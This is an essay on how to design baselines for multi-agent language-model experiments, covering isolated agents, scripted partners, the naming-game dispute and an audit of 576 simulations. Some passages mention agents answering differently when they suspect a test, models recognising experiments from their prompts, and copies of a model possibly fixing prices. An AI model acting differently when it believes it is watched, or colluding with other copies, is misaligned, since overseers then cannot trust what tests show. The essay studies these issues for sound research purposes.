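Suppose agents have to choose between options A and B, and an agent on its own picks A with probability 0.8. Two such agents agree 68 per cent of the time without communicating (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, the same calculation as for the two judges' chance agreement). If pairs that talk first agree 95 per cent of the time, contact accounts for the other 27 percentage points.

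Researchers have to do this calculation separately for each question. The 0.8 might be an average across two equal groups of questions, one where every agent picks A and one where each agent picks A with probability 0.6. Isolated pairs would then agree on 100 per cent of the first group and 52 per cent of the second, or 76 per cent overall, and contact would account for only 19 points.

The extra agreement could come from partners adjusting to each other, or from the conversation pushing every agent towards A, perhaps because A is easier to argue for. If talking raised each agent's chance of picking A to 0.974, even agents from different conversations would agree about 95 per cent of the time. Researchers can therefore compare each agent's answer with that of an agent from another conversation. Agreement of 68 per cent across these pairs would mean that talking made partners match each other,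 while 95 per cent would mean that it moved every agent towards A, which a long prompt with no partner might also have done.

### Why watching a group is not enough

Social scientists faced this problem long before language models, and Manski (1993) named it the reflection problem in *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects*. It arises when a researcher who sees only the distribution of behaviour in a population tries to infer whether a group's average behaviour influences its members. The problem resembles watching a person and their mirror image move together, since the movements alone don't show which causes the other.

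A simplified model shows the difficulty. Let p be an agent's probability of picking A, a its own tendency, p̄ the share of the group that picks A, and b the strength of the group's pull:

p = a + b × p̄

If all the agents are alike, p equals p̄, so p̄ = a / (1 − b). A group in which 80 per cent pick A therefore fits a = 0.8 with no influence (b = 0), a = 0.4 with b = 0.5, and a = 0.2 with b = 0.75 equally well. Watching the same group for longer will never show which values are right. Running the agents alone measures a directly, if isolation changes nothing else, and so distinguishes between them.

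In *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, Shalizi and Thomas (2010) extended the argument from groups to friendships. They imagine parents asking Ian whether he would jump off a bridge if his friend Joey did. Ian might say yes because Joey's example inspires him, because the two became friends through a shared love of thrills, or because the bridge is collapsing. Stopping Joey from jumping would stop Ian only if Joey influences him.

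In their proof, Joey's past behaviour is evidence about Joey's hidden traits. Friends tend to be alike, so Joey's traits indicate something about Ian's, which predict what Ian will do next. Joey's past therefore predicts Ian's future even if Joey has no influence on Ian. Controlling for Ian's own past doesn't remove the problem, and neither does adding a third friend. The researcher has to measure the relevant traits or make strong assumptions about them.

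Agents that share a base model are an extreme case, since their hidden traits are almost identical. Assigning partners at random stops similar people from choosing each other, but it does little when every possible partner is alike. The agents usually share their surroundings too, which *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) lists as a separate source of false contagion. Shalizi and Thomas note that social scientists usually can't make one person act to see whether a friend follows. With agents, researchers can run that test as often as their budget allows.

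### Isolated agents

Any agreement among agents in an isolated baseline comes from their shared disposition or from their common prompt and harness. To compare them with a group, the researcher has to pool their answers by the same rule the group used.

When the outcome is accuracy, researchers should compare a discussion group with a majority vote among agents that answer separately. If five agents are each right 70 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote is right 84 per cent of the time. A discussion group that scores 84 per cent has gained nothing over voting. Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, however, so researchers should measure the majority-vote score rather than calculate it by assuming independent errors.

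Interaction can also lower the figure measured in isolated agents, not just raise it. *Redundancy Is Not Independence* (2026) cites earlier work in which interaction magnified or overturned individual biases, or created new ones, depending on group size.

This baseline removes more than contact between agents. An isolated agent also reads less text, has fewer turns and gets no occasion to reconsider. A fairer version gives it as many turns as the group had and asks it to review its own answer each time. Even then, the comparison doesn't show which part of contact mattered, such as new facts, persuasion or the presence of a partner. Some outcomes, such as robbery in a simulated town, have no isolated version because they require another agent.

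### One agent with the same budget

A team may beat a single agent only because it used more computing. Five agents write far more than one, and models often answer better after more written reasoning. A solo baseline controls for this by giving one agent the whole task and the team's total computing budget.

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, made this comparison on questions that require several facts in sequence. They set a limit on thinking tokens, the pieces of text a model produces while reasoning, and divided it among the members of each team. In a sequential team, a planner split the question into steps and workers passed their results along. In a debate, two agents answered and criticised each other before a final model call chose the answer. In an ensemble, agents answered separately and a judge picked one answer.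 The table gives average accuracy over four models and two sets of questions.

| Thinking tokens | One agent | Sequential team | Debate | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 37.0% | 28.0% |
| 500 | 39.0% | 37.6% | 38.0% | 31.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 38.8% | 33.3% |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 38.9% | 40.3% | 37.2% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 42.0% | 42.0% |

Except at 100 tokens, which left almost no room for reasoning, Tran and Kiela found that the single agent was the best system or statistically tied with it. They explain this with a theorem from information theory, the data processing inequality. If Y is the right answer, C everything the single agent can see and M the messages that a team makes out of C, then

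I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

where I(Y; C) is the mutual information, the amount by which knowing C reduces uncertainty about Y. Messages can lose information about the answer but can't add any. The theorem assumes a reader that makes perfect use of C, and real models don't. When Tran and Kiela replaced 70 per cent of the context with random tokens, the sequential team did better than the single agent.

The single agent and the sequential team had equal token limits but did not use equal numbers of tokens. With a cap of 1,000 tokens, a single Gemini 2.5 Flash agent averaged 217 to 286 tokens of visible reasoning, depending on which system got the question right, while the sequential team averaged 483 to 565. The single agent therefore did at least as well with roughly half the reasoning, though Tran and Kiela warn that Gemini's token counts are approximate.

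A good isolated baseline differs from the interacting group only in that its agents have no contact. The ensemble doesn't meet this standard for the debate, because its agents also ran at a higher temperature, which makes answers more random, and the two designs chose the final answer differently. Debate leads the ensemble by 5.5 points at 1,000 tokens and has no lead at 10,000, but these results don't establish that contact stops helping once each agent has room to think.

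Solo baselines can also show how much performance drops when agents have to collaborate. Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025), in *The Collaboration Gap*, tested 32 models on six-by-six mazes under three conditions. In the first, one agent received the full map. In the second, one agent received two copies of the map, each with about half the squares hidden, which together showed everything. In the third, two copies of the model received one incomplete map each and had to agree on a route by talking. The score was the share of the shortest route completed, so a path that stopped two steps short on an eight-step route scored 0.75.

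Half the models were nearly perfect with the full map. About a third did significantly worse when one agent had to combine two maps, and almost all did worse when two copies of a model had to collaborate. The condition with one agent and two maps is needed to distinguish trouble with collaborating from trouble with reading a divided map.

The pairs could talk for up to 50 turns, while a solo agent had one attempt and a chance to review it, so a lack of compute is unlikely to explain the pairs' lower scores. The rules may explain part of the gap, because a pair had to agree on every move and make one move at a time. Even copies of the same model can fail to agree on a convention. In one transcript, two Grok 3 agents failed because one gave positions as row and column while the other read them as column and row. Neither noticed the mismatch at first, because the start and the goal both lay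 on the diagonal, where the two systems give the same numbers.

A solo baseline shows whether a team is worth its cost, but not whether its members influenced one another. It is of little use for studying collusion or feuds, which require more than one agent.

### Scripted and random partners

In a live pair, each agent's behaviour affects the other's. A scripted partner follows a fixed program, such as always sharing or always cheating, so it can influence the agent without being influenced in return. If the agent treats a cheat differently from a sharer and nothing else differs, the partner's conduct caused the difference. Tran and Yu's forced price cut was a script with a single move.

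A script cannot adapt, so anything that depends on mutual adjustment disappears. A script may also create situations that live agents would never reach. For example, an agent might retaliate after ten betrayals in a row, but that matters little if no live partner betrays it more than once.

Researchers can also replace every agent with a coin toss and check whether the main result still appears. Itkin (2026) did this in *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* with EconAgent, a simulated economy in which language-model households decide each month whether to work and how much to spend. EconAgent was known for reproducing Okun's law, the tendency of output to fall as unemployment rises, with a correlation of −0.918. When Itkin's households decided by coin toss whether to work, the correlation was −0.998. The law appears whatever the agents do because the simulation calculates output almost directly from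 the number of people working.

The same economy also produced a Phillips curve, in which inflation falls as unemployment rises. The curve vanished when Itkin simulated households without a tendency to work more as prices rose, so it did depend on the agents' behaviour.

A random baseline would also help to interpret *Do Agent Societies Develop Intellectual Elites?* (Venkatesh and Cui, 2026), which reports that a few agents come to dominate the reasoning in groups of up to 512 agents sharing one model. The agents worked through branching trees of tasks, and a large branch can generate a lot of activity for whichever agent happens to start it. Agents that chose their next task at random from the same trees would show how much inequality the trees produce by themselves.

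### Replaying a recorded partner

Replay lies between a script and a live partner. The researcher records one agent's messages in a real conversation, then gives them to a new agent. The text is as natural as in a live conversation, but the partner no longer responds to what the new agent writes.

In the two-option example, suppose isolated agents agree 68 per cent of the time, agents with a replayed partner 85 per cent, and live pairs 95 per cent. Hearing a partner would account for 17 points of the increase and mutual adjustment for the other 10. The replay comparison works well when the recording consists of bids or moves. In free conversation, the recorded replies soon stop fitting what the new agent says, and the new agent may respond to the mismatch.

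For that reason, researchers may do better to replay only the opening. Davidson and colleagues had OpenAI's strong o3 model start a maze conversation with the weaker GPT-4.1 mini, froze the first turns, and then replaced o3 with a second copy of the weak model. A single opening message from o3 raised the score substantially above that of weak pairs that wrote their own opening. Two copies of GPT-4.1 mini finished the maze in both cases, so the opening must have made the difference. When o3 wrote that message, it had seen only its own half of the map and could not have revealed the route. The message set out how to name the squares and asked for the missing information.

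### Labels without meaning

If every agent in a group ends up choosing "yes", the reason may be the word itself. To rule this out, researchers can give the options meaningless names and keep swapping which name goes with which option, so that a preference for one name doesn't favour either option.

*1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* (Öz, August 2026) reported on a *Science Advances* study of groups of up to 1,000 agents. The study's preprint, *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, 2024), describes the procedure. There were two options, and half the agents started with each. At every step, a program picked one agent at random, showed it a list of all the others with the option each supported, and asked which option it would support. The agents had no memory of earlier steps, and the prompt did not ask them to agree.

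The program labeled the options "k" and "z" and randomly swapped the labels during the run. An agent with a preference for "k" would therefore support each option about half the time, so that preference could not produce a consensus. Swapping works only for mild preferences. The models favored "yes" over "no" so strongly that their responses stayed distorted after swapping. An agent that always answers "yes" would appear to choose at random.

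Even a mild shared preference can decide the outcome if researchers leave it in place. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) measured groups' collective preference for the favoured word when agents settled on one of two words. For one pair of words, this preference rose from 0.63 in the smallest of four group sizes to 1.00, or certainty, in the largest. In such a case, interaction amplifies the agents' shared disposition rather than simply adding to it.

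De Marzo and colleagues described the majority in a group of N agents by m, the number supporting the first option minus the number supporting the second, divided by N. The probability that an agent then chose the first option was close to

P(m) = ½ [tanh(βm) + 1]

where tanh is an S-shaped curve and β, the "majority force", measures how strongly agents follow the majority. Suppose 30 of 50 agents support the first option, so m is 0.2. If β is 0, the next agent tosses a coin. If β is 1, it joins the majority with a probability of almost exactly 60 per cent, and the majority stays about the same size. If β is 2, the probability is 69 per cent and the majority tends to grow. For every last agent to agree within a reasonable time, β has to exceed roughly half the natural logarithm of N, which is about 2 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000.

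In groups of 50, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo reached full agreement in all 20 runs, while Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5 Turbo never did. For most models, β fell as groups grew. De Marzo and colleagues estimated that the largest group that could still agree was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had not reached its limit at 1,000 agents. The timing data for GPT-4 Turbo at 1,000 agents come from a single run.

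Swapping the labels rules out a shared preference for one option, so the agents must have been responding to the others' choices. They do share a tendency to follow majorities, but here that tendency is how the interaction works, not a rival explanation. Swapping the labels doesn't rule out the possibility that the prompt encouraged agents to follow the others, since it called them "friends" and gave the agent nothing else to go on. De Marzo and colleagues tried five wordings, including one with "people", and the most advanced models' behavior hardly changed. *Who Is the Influencer?* (2026) uses a simpler prompt that describes only players repeatedly choosing a label for the same thing. It also shuffles the order of the options at every query.

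Itkin repeated the study and questioned what the size limit means. When Itkin added one sentence with the vote count to GPT-4o's prompt, β stopped falling and the limit disappeared. GPT-4o could also identify the more common option in lists of any length when that was the only question, and De Marzo and colleagues found no major decline in simple counting. GPT-4o apparently can count the list when told to, but doesn't do so reliably when choosing a side. If so, the limit of 80 partly reflects how the harness presents the votes.

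### Riedl's guessing game

Researchers can also build a baseline from the group's own log. They shuffle the log to remove one kind of link between the agents, recalculate the result, and repeat this many times to see whether the real log's result is unusual compared with the shuffled ones.

*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) applied this to a game in which thinking alike is a handicap. Ten GPT-4.1 agents each name a whole number from 0 to 50, and the numbers have to add up to a hidden target. The agents don't know how many others there are or what they guessed. After each round, they all learn only whether the total was too high or too low.

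Suppose the target is 137. If all ten agents guess 13, the total is 130, which is too low. If they all guess 14, the total is 140, which is too high. Ten identical agents can alternate between these guesses forever. They succeed if, for example, seven guess 14 and three guess 13. Riedl checked this with scripted agents that always guessed the midpoint of the remaining range. These agents solved the game only when the target was divisible by the group size.

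Riedl ran 200 groups with each of three prompts. The plain prompt explained the game and recommended the midpoint strategy. The persona prompt also gave each agent a character, such as a Serbian quantum engineer who likes classical music. The third prompt kept the personas and told agents to consider what others might guess and adjust their own guesses to complement the group.

Riedl then looked for synergy, which is information that two sources provide together but neither provides alone. Imagine a lamp with two switches that is on when exactly one switch is up. If each switch is equally likely to be up or down, seeing one of them reveals nothing about the lamp, while seeing both reveals everything. In general, the information that sources X₁ and X₂ carry about an outcome Y has four parts:

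I(X₁, X₂; Y) = redundant + unique to X₁ + unique to X₂ + synergistic

Redundant information is available from either source. The data give only three quantities for these four unknowns: the information in X₁, in X₂ and in both. One more assumption is therefore necessary. A common one, which Riedl used as a check, sets redundancy equal to the smaller of the two separate amounts. It follows that

synergy = I(X₁, X₂; Y) − max[I(X₁; Y), I(X₂; Y)]

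For the lamp, this is 1 − 0 = 1 bit. For two agents that always make the same guess, it is zero, because the second guess adds no information to the first.

One of Riedl's measures applies this to pairs, asking how well two agents' current guesses jointly predict their next two guesses. Another concerns the whole group:

S = I(Vₜ; Vₜ₊₁) − Σ I(Xₖ,ₜ; Vₜ₊₁)

Vₜ is the group's error in round t, and Xₖ,ₜ is agent k's guess minus an equal share of the target. S is positive if the group's error predicts its next error better than the individual guesses do when their separate contributions are added up.

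The table shows what different shuffles of the log keep and destroy.

| Shuffle | Keeps | Destroys |
|---|---|---|
| Swap guesses among agents within each round | The guesses and the total in every round | Stable roles, such as one agent always guessing low |
| Shift each agent's series by a different number of rounds | Each agent's habits and most of its own sequence | Which guesses occurred together |
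| Reorder blocks of rounds for all agents at once | Who guessed what in the same round | The order of events, except within a block |

A result depended on who the agents were if it disappears when they swap guesses, and on timing if it disappears when their series no longer line up. In the main text, Riedl describes the time shuffle as shifting the series, but the appendix describes it as reordering blocks for all agents together. These are different baselines, so anyone replicating the study would have to choose between them.

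### Strong tests and weak effects

Riedl concludes that the groups were more than collections of individuals, and that the prompts changed how they coordinated. Agents differed more from one another with personas than with the plain prompt, and most with the third prompt. The third prompt was also the only one with which the guesses of three agents jointly predicted the group's next error better than in shuffled logs. Synergy between pairs, by contrast, was significant in 37 per cent of groups with the plain prompt and 44 per cent with personas, but in only 18 per cent with the third prompt.

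The success rate did not differ significantly between the three prompts. Riedl found that success was associated with the combination of high synergy and high redundancy (p = 0.014), but not with either alone. The third prompt's estimated benefit through synergy was just short of significance (p = 0.053). If that benefit is real, it was either too small to detect in the success rate or offset by some harm from the same prompt.

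For the group measure S, only about 3.5 per cent of groups were individually significant at the 5 per cent level. That is about 21 of 600, when chance alone would produce 30. Yet the combined test gave a p-value below 10⁻¹⁶. Both figures can be correct, because Fisher's method, which Riedl used, adds up evidence from every group:

X² = −2 Σ ln(p)

If all 600 groups had a p-value of 0.2, none would be significant alone, but the sum would be about 1,931, against an expected 1,200 with no effect. An excess that large would almost never occur by chance. The share of significant groups is little evidence of an effect by itself. With Llama 3.1 8B, 3.3 per cent of groups were significant, almost the same share as with GPT-4.1, but the combined p-value was 1.

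The combined test rejects the hypothesis that no group departs from the baseline, but it doesn't show that the departure is large or that most groups share it. The test also adds up small flaws in the baseline just as it adds up small effects, and the time shuffle may have such a flaw. Reordering the rounds removes coordination, but it also removes the ordinary effect of feedback, in which agents guess lower after being told "too high". That feedback depends on the total and only slightly on any one guess. Ten agents that responded to it with some randomness, and never considered the others, could therefore produce a positive S that disappears in shuffled logs.

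Riedl tried to remove this effect by subtracting either the trend over time or the behaviour of the scripted midpoint guessers. The two methods gave opposite results in a version of the pair measure that sorted guesses into three levels. Subtracting the trend left significant synergy with the plain and persona prompts but not with the third prompt (p = 0.991), while subtracting the scripted behaviour left it only with the third (p = 0.025). Riedl considers the scripted baseline stricter and attributes the result from subtracting the trend to sparse data. But the scripted agents were identical and never varied, unlike real agents. A closer baseline would give each scripted agent the step sizes and randomness of one real agent.

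In October 2026, Riedl and Rosas proposed a general rule in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*. A group's behaviour is emergent only if it carries synergistic information about outcomes that matter for the task. Under this rule, near-unanimous votes like those in the Claude town would not count as emergence, because perfectly synchronised copies can supply only redundant information.

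Riedl and Rosas acknowledge that researchers define redundancy in several ways, that some of these definitions have incompatible requirements, and that none is best for every purpose. A full decomposition also becomes unmanageable with six or more sources, so Riedl examined ten agents in pairs and groups of three.

The decomposition separates agents that duplicate each other from agents that complement each other, but it doesn't show why they duplicate each other. Two copies that would have agreed anyway can leave the same logs as two agents where one persuaded the other, and the decomposition then gives both pairs the same redundancy. A baseline in which each agent runs alone would tell the two pairs apart.

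## Whether agents follow instructions, remember an experiment or respond to each other

Comparing interacting agents with agents run alone shows how much contact changes their behaviour, but not why. Suppose two agents earn points for choosing the same letter, and one copies its partner's last choice. It may be following a prompt that told players to cooperate. It may recognise the game from textbooks and do what players in textbooks do. It may suspect that it is being tested and pick the answer it expects the tester to want. Or it may have noticed that its partner keeps choosing Q.

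A researcher can tell these causes apart by changing one thing at a time. If the agent is following an instruction, it should stop copying when the researcher deletes the instruction. If it is recalling a known experiment, it should keep copying even after the rules change to make copying a bad move. If it suspects a test, its behaviour should depend on whether it thinks anyone is grading it, even in a game that nobody has written about. If it is responding to its partner, changing only the partner's behaviour should change its choice.

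The causes can also combine. For example, an agent may have learned from textbooks that copying a partner works, and then copy a live partner. A dispute about one of the field's best-known experiments depends largely on this combination.

### The naming game

Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) asked whether a group of agents can settle on a shared name when no agent can see the group. Their study, *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (published in *Science Advances* in 2025), uses the naming game, a standard model of how populations come to share words.

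At each step, a program picked two of 24 agents at random. Each chose one of ten letters without seeing the other's choice. If the letters matched, both agents gained 100 points, and if not, both lost 50. The prompt gave each agent its five most recent rounds, with both players' choices and the points. It described a "partnership game" between Player 1 and Player 2, and did not mention the other 22 agents or that partners changed. The program reshuffled the list of letters every time so that no letter was favored by its position. All agents in a group used the same base model, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, Llama 3 or Llama 3.1.

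Groups on all four models came to agree on a single letter. Groups of 200 agents and groups that chose from 26 letters also agreed. These agents saw only their own recent rounds, unlike those in De Marzo and colleagues' consensus experiment, so agreement had to spread from pair to pair.

All the letters earned the same reward, so groups should have settled on each about equally often, but they chose some much more than others. This was partly because the agents shared preferences. When the whole alphabet was on offer, groups always settled on A, because individual agents strongly preferred it. But groups of Llama 3.1 agents offered only Q and M favoured M, even though an individual agent with an empty memory chose M in 50.8 per cent of 10,000 trials, which is not a statistically significant preference.

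Flint Ashery and colleagues traced this collective bias to the third round. After one success, an agent repeated its letter 99.4 per cent of the time, and after one failure it switched to its partner's letter 97.3 per cent of the time. These tendencies nearly cancelled out between the two letters. But by the third round, an agent could have two failures in its memory. An agent that had played M against Q and then Q against M chose M next in 84.8 per cent of cases. With the letters swapped, it chose Q in only 45.1 per cent. The two figures would be equal if the letters were interchangeable to the model.

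The paper concludes that a group can develop a bias that its members don't have in isolation, but that depends on what counts as isolation. The percentages describe how one agent responds to a given history, so a researcher could find the same preference by showing a lone agent an invented history. Llama 3.1 seems to have a disposition towards M that doesn't show when its memory is empty, and interacting with other agents produces the histories that bring it out. For a game with memory, an isolated baseline should include agents whose memories are already full.

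In a further experiment, the researchers started with groups that all agreed on one letter and added committed agents, which always played the other. With enough committed agents, the whole group switched. The share required ranged from 2 per cent with Llama 3, or about one agent in 48, to a majority of 67 per cent with Llama 2. Some of this range may come from the design, because the Llama 3 agents remembered only three rounds and the others five, and a shorter memory should make a convention easier to overturn. Llama 3.1 groups that started in agreement on the weaker letter, Q, switched to M without any committed agents.

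### Two objections

In *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage* (2025), the sociologist Christopher Barrie and the computational social scientist Petter Törnberg offered two more ordinary explanations.

Barrie and Törnberg's first objection concerns the software. In the classic naming game, each player keeps a list of words and, after a match, deletes every word except the one that matched. They found this pruning rule in the study's published code. If the program prunes an agent's options, the agent has to repeat a successful word, and the repetition needs no other explanation.

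The second objection is recall, which Barrie and Törnberg call data leakage. The scientific literature on coordination games is probably in the models' training data, so the agents may be reproducing results from that literature. To test this, they gave the rules of the game to 14 models and asked each one, ten times, whether the setup resembled any model or theory in social science, what the best move was after a success, and how the game would "converge globally". GPT-4.1 coded the answers, and Barrie and Törnberg checked its coding by hand. Most models recognised a coordination game and recommended repeating the successful choice. They were worse at predicting that the game would converge on one choice, though many did.

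The argument from recall needs four premises:

1. The models recognise the game.
2. They know that repeating a successful choice is the best move.
3. They know that such games end in general agreement.
4. They choose as they do because of this knowledge.

Barrie and Törnberg don't claim to have proved the fourth. They argue that agents would produce the same data whether they were developing a convention or imitating published accounts of conventions. They add that a similar effect can occur in people, since economics students reach the textbook outcome in coordination games more often than others do.

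### Which premises survive

The objection about pruning looks weak, although the researchers' answer to it is unclear. In their *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli defend pruning as an integral part of the naming game and write that they implemented it "accordingly". But their original paper describes pruning only for the mathematical model they compare the agents with, and describes the agents as choosing from the full list every time.

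The results fit the second description. Llama 3.1 agents with one success in memory still chose the other letter in up to 1 per cent of cases, and a group in complete agreement on Q drifted to M. Neither could have happened if the program had removed the other letter. Removing it would have made little difference anyway, because the agents repeated a successful letter 99.4 per cent of the time when both letters were available. Running the experiment without the disputed line of code would be an easy way to settle the question.

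The first premise, about recall, holds in part. The models recognised a coordination game, but Barrie and Törnberg acknowledge that GPT-4.1, whose answer they print, did not identify the naming game. They also worded their question in a way that encouraged the models to find a resemblance.

The second premise is true, but it is poor evidence of recall. The prompt states that a match earns 100 points and a mismatch loses 50, so an agent that had never read game theory could work out that it should repeat a successful letter. Flint Ashery and colleagues accept that the agents may have made this inference and do not consider it a problem.

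The third premise is the weakest. The question about how the game would "converge globally" presupposed convergence, and GPT-4.1 answered by describing two players who stick with their first match. Flint Ashery and colleagues then asked eight models, five times each, whether they were playing against a single player or a whole population, and every answer was a single player. Most of the literature on the naming game is about populations, so models drawing on it might be expected to mention one.

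Advice for two players also doesn't explain agreement among 24. Flint Ashery and colleagues point out that if each agent kept the first letter that produced a match, different pairs would settle on different letters. A more flexible rule, in which every agent repeats its letter after a success and takes its partner's letter after a failure, wouldn't produce agreement either. When an agent playing Q meets one playing M, they swap letters, so the number of agents on each letter never changes. The groups in the experiment did agree, so the agents must have used more of their history than the last round.

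This does not rule out a modified version of the recall argument. Agents may have learned from their training data to favour whichever choice has worked most often recently. That rule could well bring a group to agreement, and an agent could follow it without knowing that the group exists.

The reply also argues that agents executing a memorised solution would have kept to the established letter whatever a committed minority did. The agents' switching rules out a fixed script, but an agent that had memorised the advice to match its partner would also switch once it kept meeting partners that played the other letter. The size of the minority needed to cause a switch may be better evidence against memorisation. The tipping point is about 25 per cent in experiments with people and 10 to 40 per cent in theoretical models, so if the agents were reproducing the literature, their tipping points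 should not have ranged from 2 to 67 per cent.

The Llama 3.1 groups that switched from Q to M on their own are the hardest to explain by recall. Every round in their memories was a success with Q, and all the textbook advice favours repeating a success. But the switch isn't evidence of social influence either, because no agent arrived with a different letter. The change must have started with the model's own inclination towards M and then spread as the agents met.

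Neither side tested the fourth premise. Both asked models about the game before any rounds had taken place, without changing what the models knew. During play, an agent sees a "partner" whose choices change erratically from round to round, and it may conclude that it is facing several partners, as some people did in earlier laboratory versions of the game. Flint Ashery and colleagues leave this question to later work and concede that it would be hard to show conclusively whether a prompt overrides what a model already knows.

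Instructions may have contributed as well. The prompt told agents to think step by step and added that "examining history explicitly is important". Agreement depends on agents using their history, so that sentence may have made agreement more likely. The word "partnership" may matter too, since the researchers found that agents often treated the other player as an opponent and sometimes accepted a loss to harm it. The researchers got the same results with a bullet-point prompt and a narrative one, but testing this explanation would require removing the sentence about history.

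To test the fourth premise, a researcher could change the payoffs so that the remembered advice fails. Suppose a match still earns 100 points, except that an agent loses 50 whenever it plays the letter that earned it points in the round before. Agents that rely on the textbook would keep repeating successes, while agents that respond to the payoffs would stop. The researcher could cross this change with a change in wording, describing the game either in the original words or as two machines choosing settings on a production line. If the familiar words made agents repeat successes more often under the new payoffs, recall would be affecting their choices. If the wording made no difference and the agents followed the payoffs, that would count against the fourth premise.

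To find out whether agents respond to one another, the researcher would give some agents live partners and others a recorded history from a different group. Barrie and Törnberg doubt that disguising a game is enough to hide its structure. They would accept a completely new game, but note that researchers would also have to learn something interesting about human behaviour from it.

### An audit of 576 simulations

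*The PIMMUR Principles* (September 2026 version) examines how common these problems are by auditing 576 simulations from 350 papers published between December 2022 and May 2026. It assesses each simulation against six principles, whose initials spell PIMMUR. The table gives the share of simulations that met each principle, excluding those with too little reported to judge.

| Principle | What it requires | Share that met it |
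|---|---|---|
| Profile | Agents differ in background, role or personality | 85.4% |
| Interaction | Agents react to each other, not to figures supplied by the researcher | 92.6% |
| Memory | Agents carry information from one round to the next | 83.5% |
| Minimal control | The prompt doesn't push agents towards the expected result | 46.7% |
| Unawareness | At most two of six current models can identify the experiment from its prompt | 37.7% |
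| Realism | The researchers compare the results with data on people | 36.1% |

The audit found that 91.1 per cent of the simulations broke at least one principle and only 14 met all six. Because of missing information, the audit probably overlooked more violations than it wrongly recorded, so the researchers treat the shares in the table as upper limits.

To measure recognition, they showed the prompts to six models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, and asked what each simulation was for. A correct answer had to name the phenomenon and explain how it works. The models were right in 65.2 per cent of cases. The rate was 95 per cent for bargaining games such as the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a division of money and the other can reject it, and 91 per cent for public goods games. It was only 25 per cent for open-ended agent societies. Flint Ashery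 and colleagues had the same concern about the ultimatum game. In their informal trials in early 2024, most models reported basing their choices on the literature.

In an earlier pilot on 39 papers, with models such as GPT-4o and Claude 4, the recognition rate was 50.8 per cent. The researchers conclude that the problem grows as models become more capable. That is plausible, but the two figures come from different prompts as well as different models. Showing all 576 prompts to the older models would help show how much of the difference is due to the models.

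The six models also judged whether each prompt steered agents towards the result. On average they flagged 50.6 per cent of prompts, ranging from 27 per cent for Gemini 3.7 Flash to 72 per cent for GPT-5.6 Terra. Their agreement with human coders on 33 simulations, measured by Cohen's kappa, ranged from 0.24 to 0.61, with a mean of 0.49. The models tended to flag personality traits, which the human coders considered a legitimate way to make agents differ. The 50.6 per cent figure is therefore a rough estimate and may be too high.

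Not every violation matters for every study. The researchers were concerned with claims about human society, and they exclude work that is only about how a group of machines behaves. Suppose a company wants to know whether ten copies of one model will fix prices. Ten identical agents without personalities are the right subjects, and the company doesn't need human data. Its experiment would fail on profile and realism, but those failures wouldn't matter for its question. The company would still need to know whether it had asked for high prices in its prompt and whether the agents had recognised a pricing experiment. The results for minimal control and unawareness are therefore more relevant to such experiments than the headline figure of 91.1 per cent.

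### Five reproductions

The audit shows only that many experiments could have gone wrong in these ways. The researchers therefore repeated five of them, first as published and then with the violations removed. They chose studies with public code that broke at least one of the two principles on control and awareness and that compared agents with people, so the five are not a random sample.

| Phenomenon | Main change | As published | After the change |
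|---|---|---|---|
| Fake news | Delete an instruction to show confirmation bias | 56.1% of agents believe the story at the end | 32.8% |
| Social balance | Replace stated relationships with conversation, and add personalities | 60.7% of outcomes balanced | 34.4% |
| Telephone game | Delete an instruction to be as accurate as possible | Messages keep more of their meaning | Meaning fades faster (p < 0.0001) |
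| Herd effect | Replace stated vote counts with a discussion | More agents change their answers | Fewer do (odds ratio 1.54) |
| Network growth | Replace stated friend counts with conversation | Power law, exponent 1.90 | Power law, exponent 2.13 |

The fake-news experiment, originally by Liu and colleagues (2024), is the cleanest of the five because the researchers deleted only one instruction, which told agents that people often show confirmation bias and that "you should demonstrate a similar tendency". Without it, the final share of believers fell by 23 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 11.5 to 35.1). When the researchers reworded the prompts in ways that should not matter, the fall was 16 points. The published p-value of 0.011 doesn't match the test statistic, which implies a value below 0.001, but the result is significant either way. *The PIMMUR Principles* says belief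 "largely collapsed", which is too strong because about a third of the agents still believed the story.

Cisneros-Velarde (2024) had studied social balance, the theory that groups of three tend towards certain patterns, such as two friends with a common enemy. In the original study, each agent read in its prompt who liked whom, then answered whether its opinion of another agent would be positive or negative. Some agents named the theory in their reasoning. In the new version, agents had personalities, talked to each other and described their feelings in their own words. A program scored these descriptions as positive or negative.

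The researchers attribute the lower share of balanced outcomes to the agents no longer recognising the theory. When they tested the changes in steps, conversation alone made almost no difference, the version with personalities lowered the share by 14 points, and the version with the disguise lowered it by 26, which is the entire gap. If each version included the changes before it, as seems likely from the numbers, the disguise accounts for only about 12 of those points. The new scoring could also have contributed, since a program that counts polite wording as friendship would miss a feud between agents who stay polite.

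In the telephone game from a different Liu and colleagues (2025), 15 agents pass a message down a line. The original prompt tells them to be as accurate as possible. The researchers also tested one variant without that instruction and another that tells agents to be as inaccurate as possible. They report no significant difference between these two variants (p = 0.079), but a larger sample might well show one, so the result isn't evidence that the two are the same.

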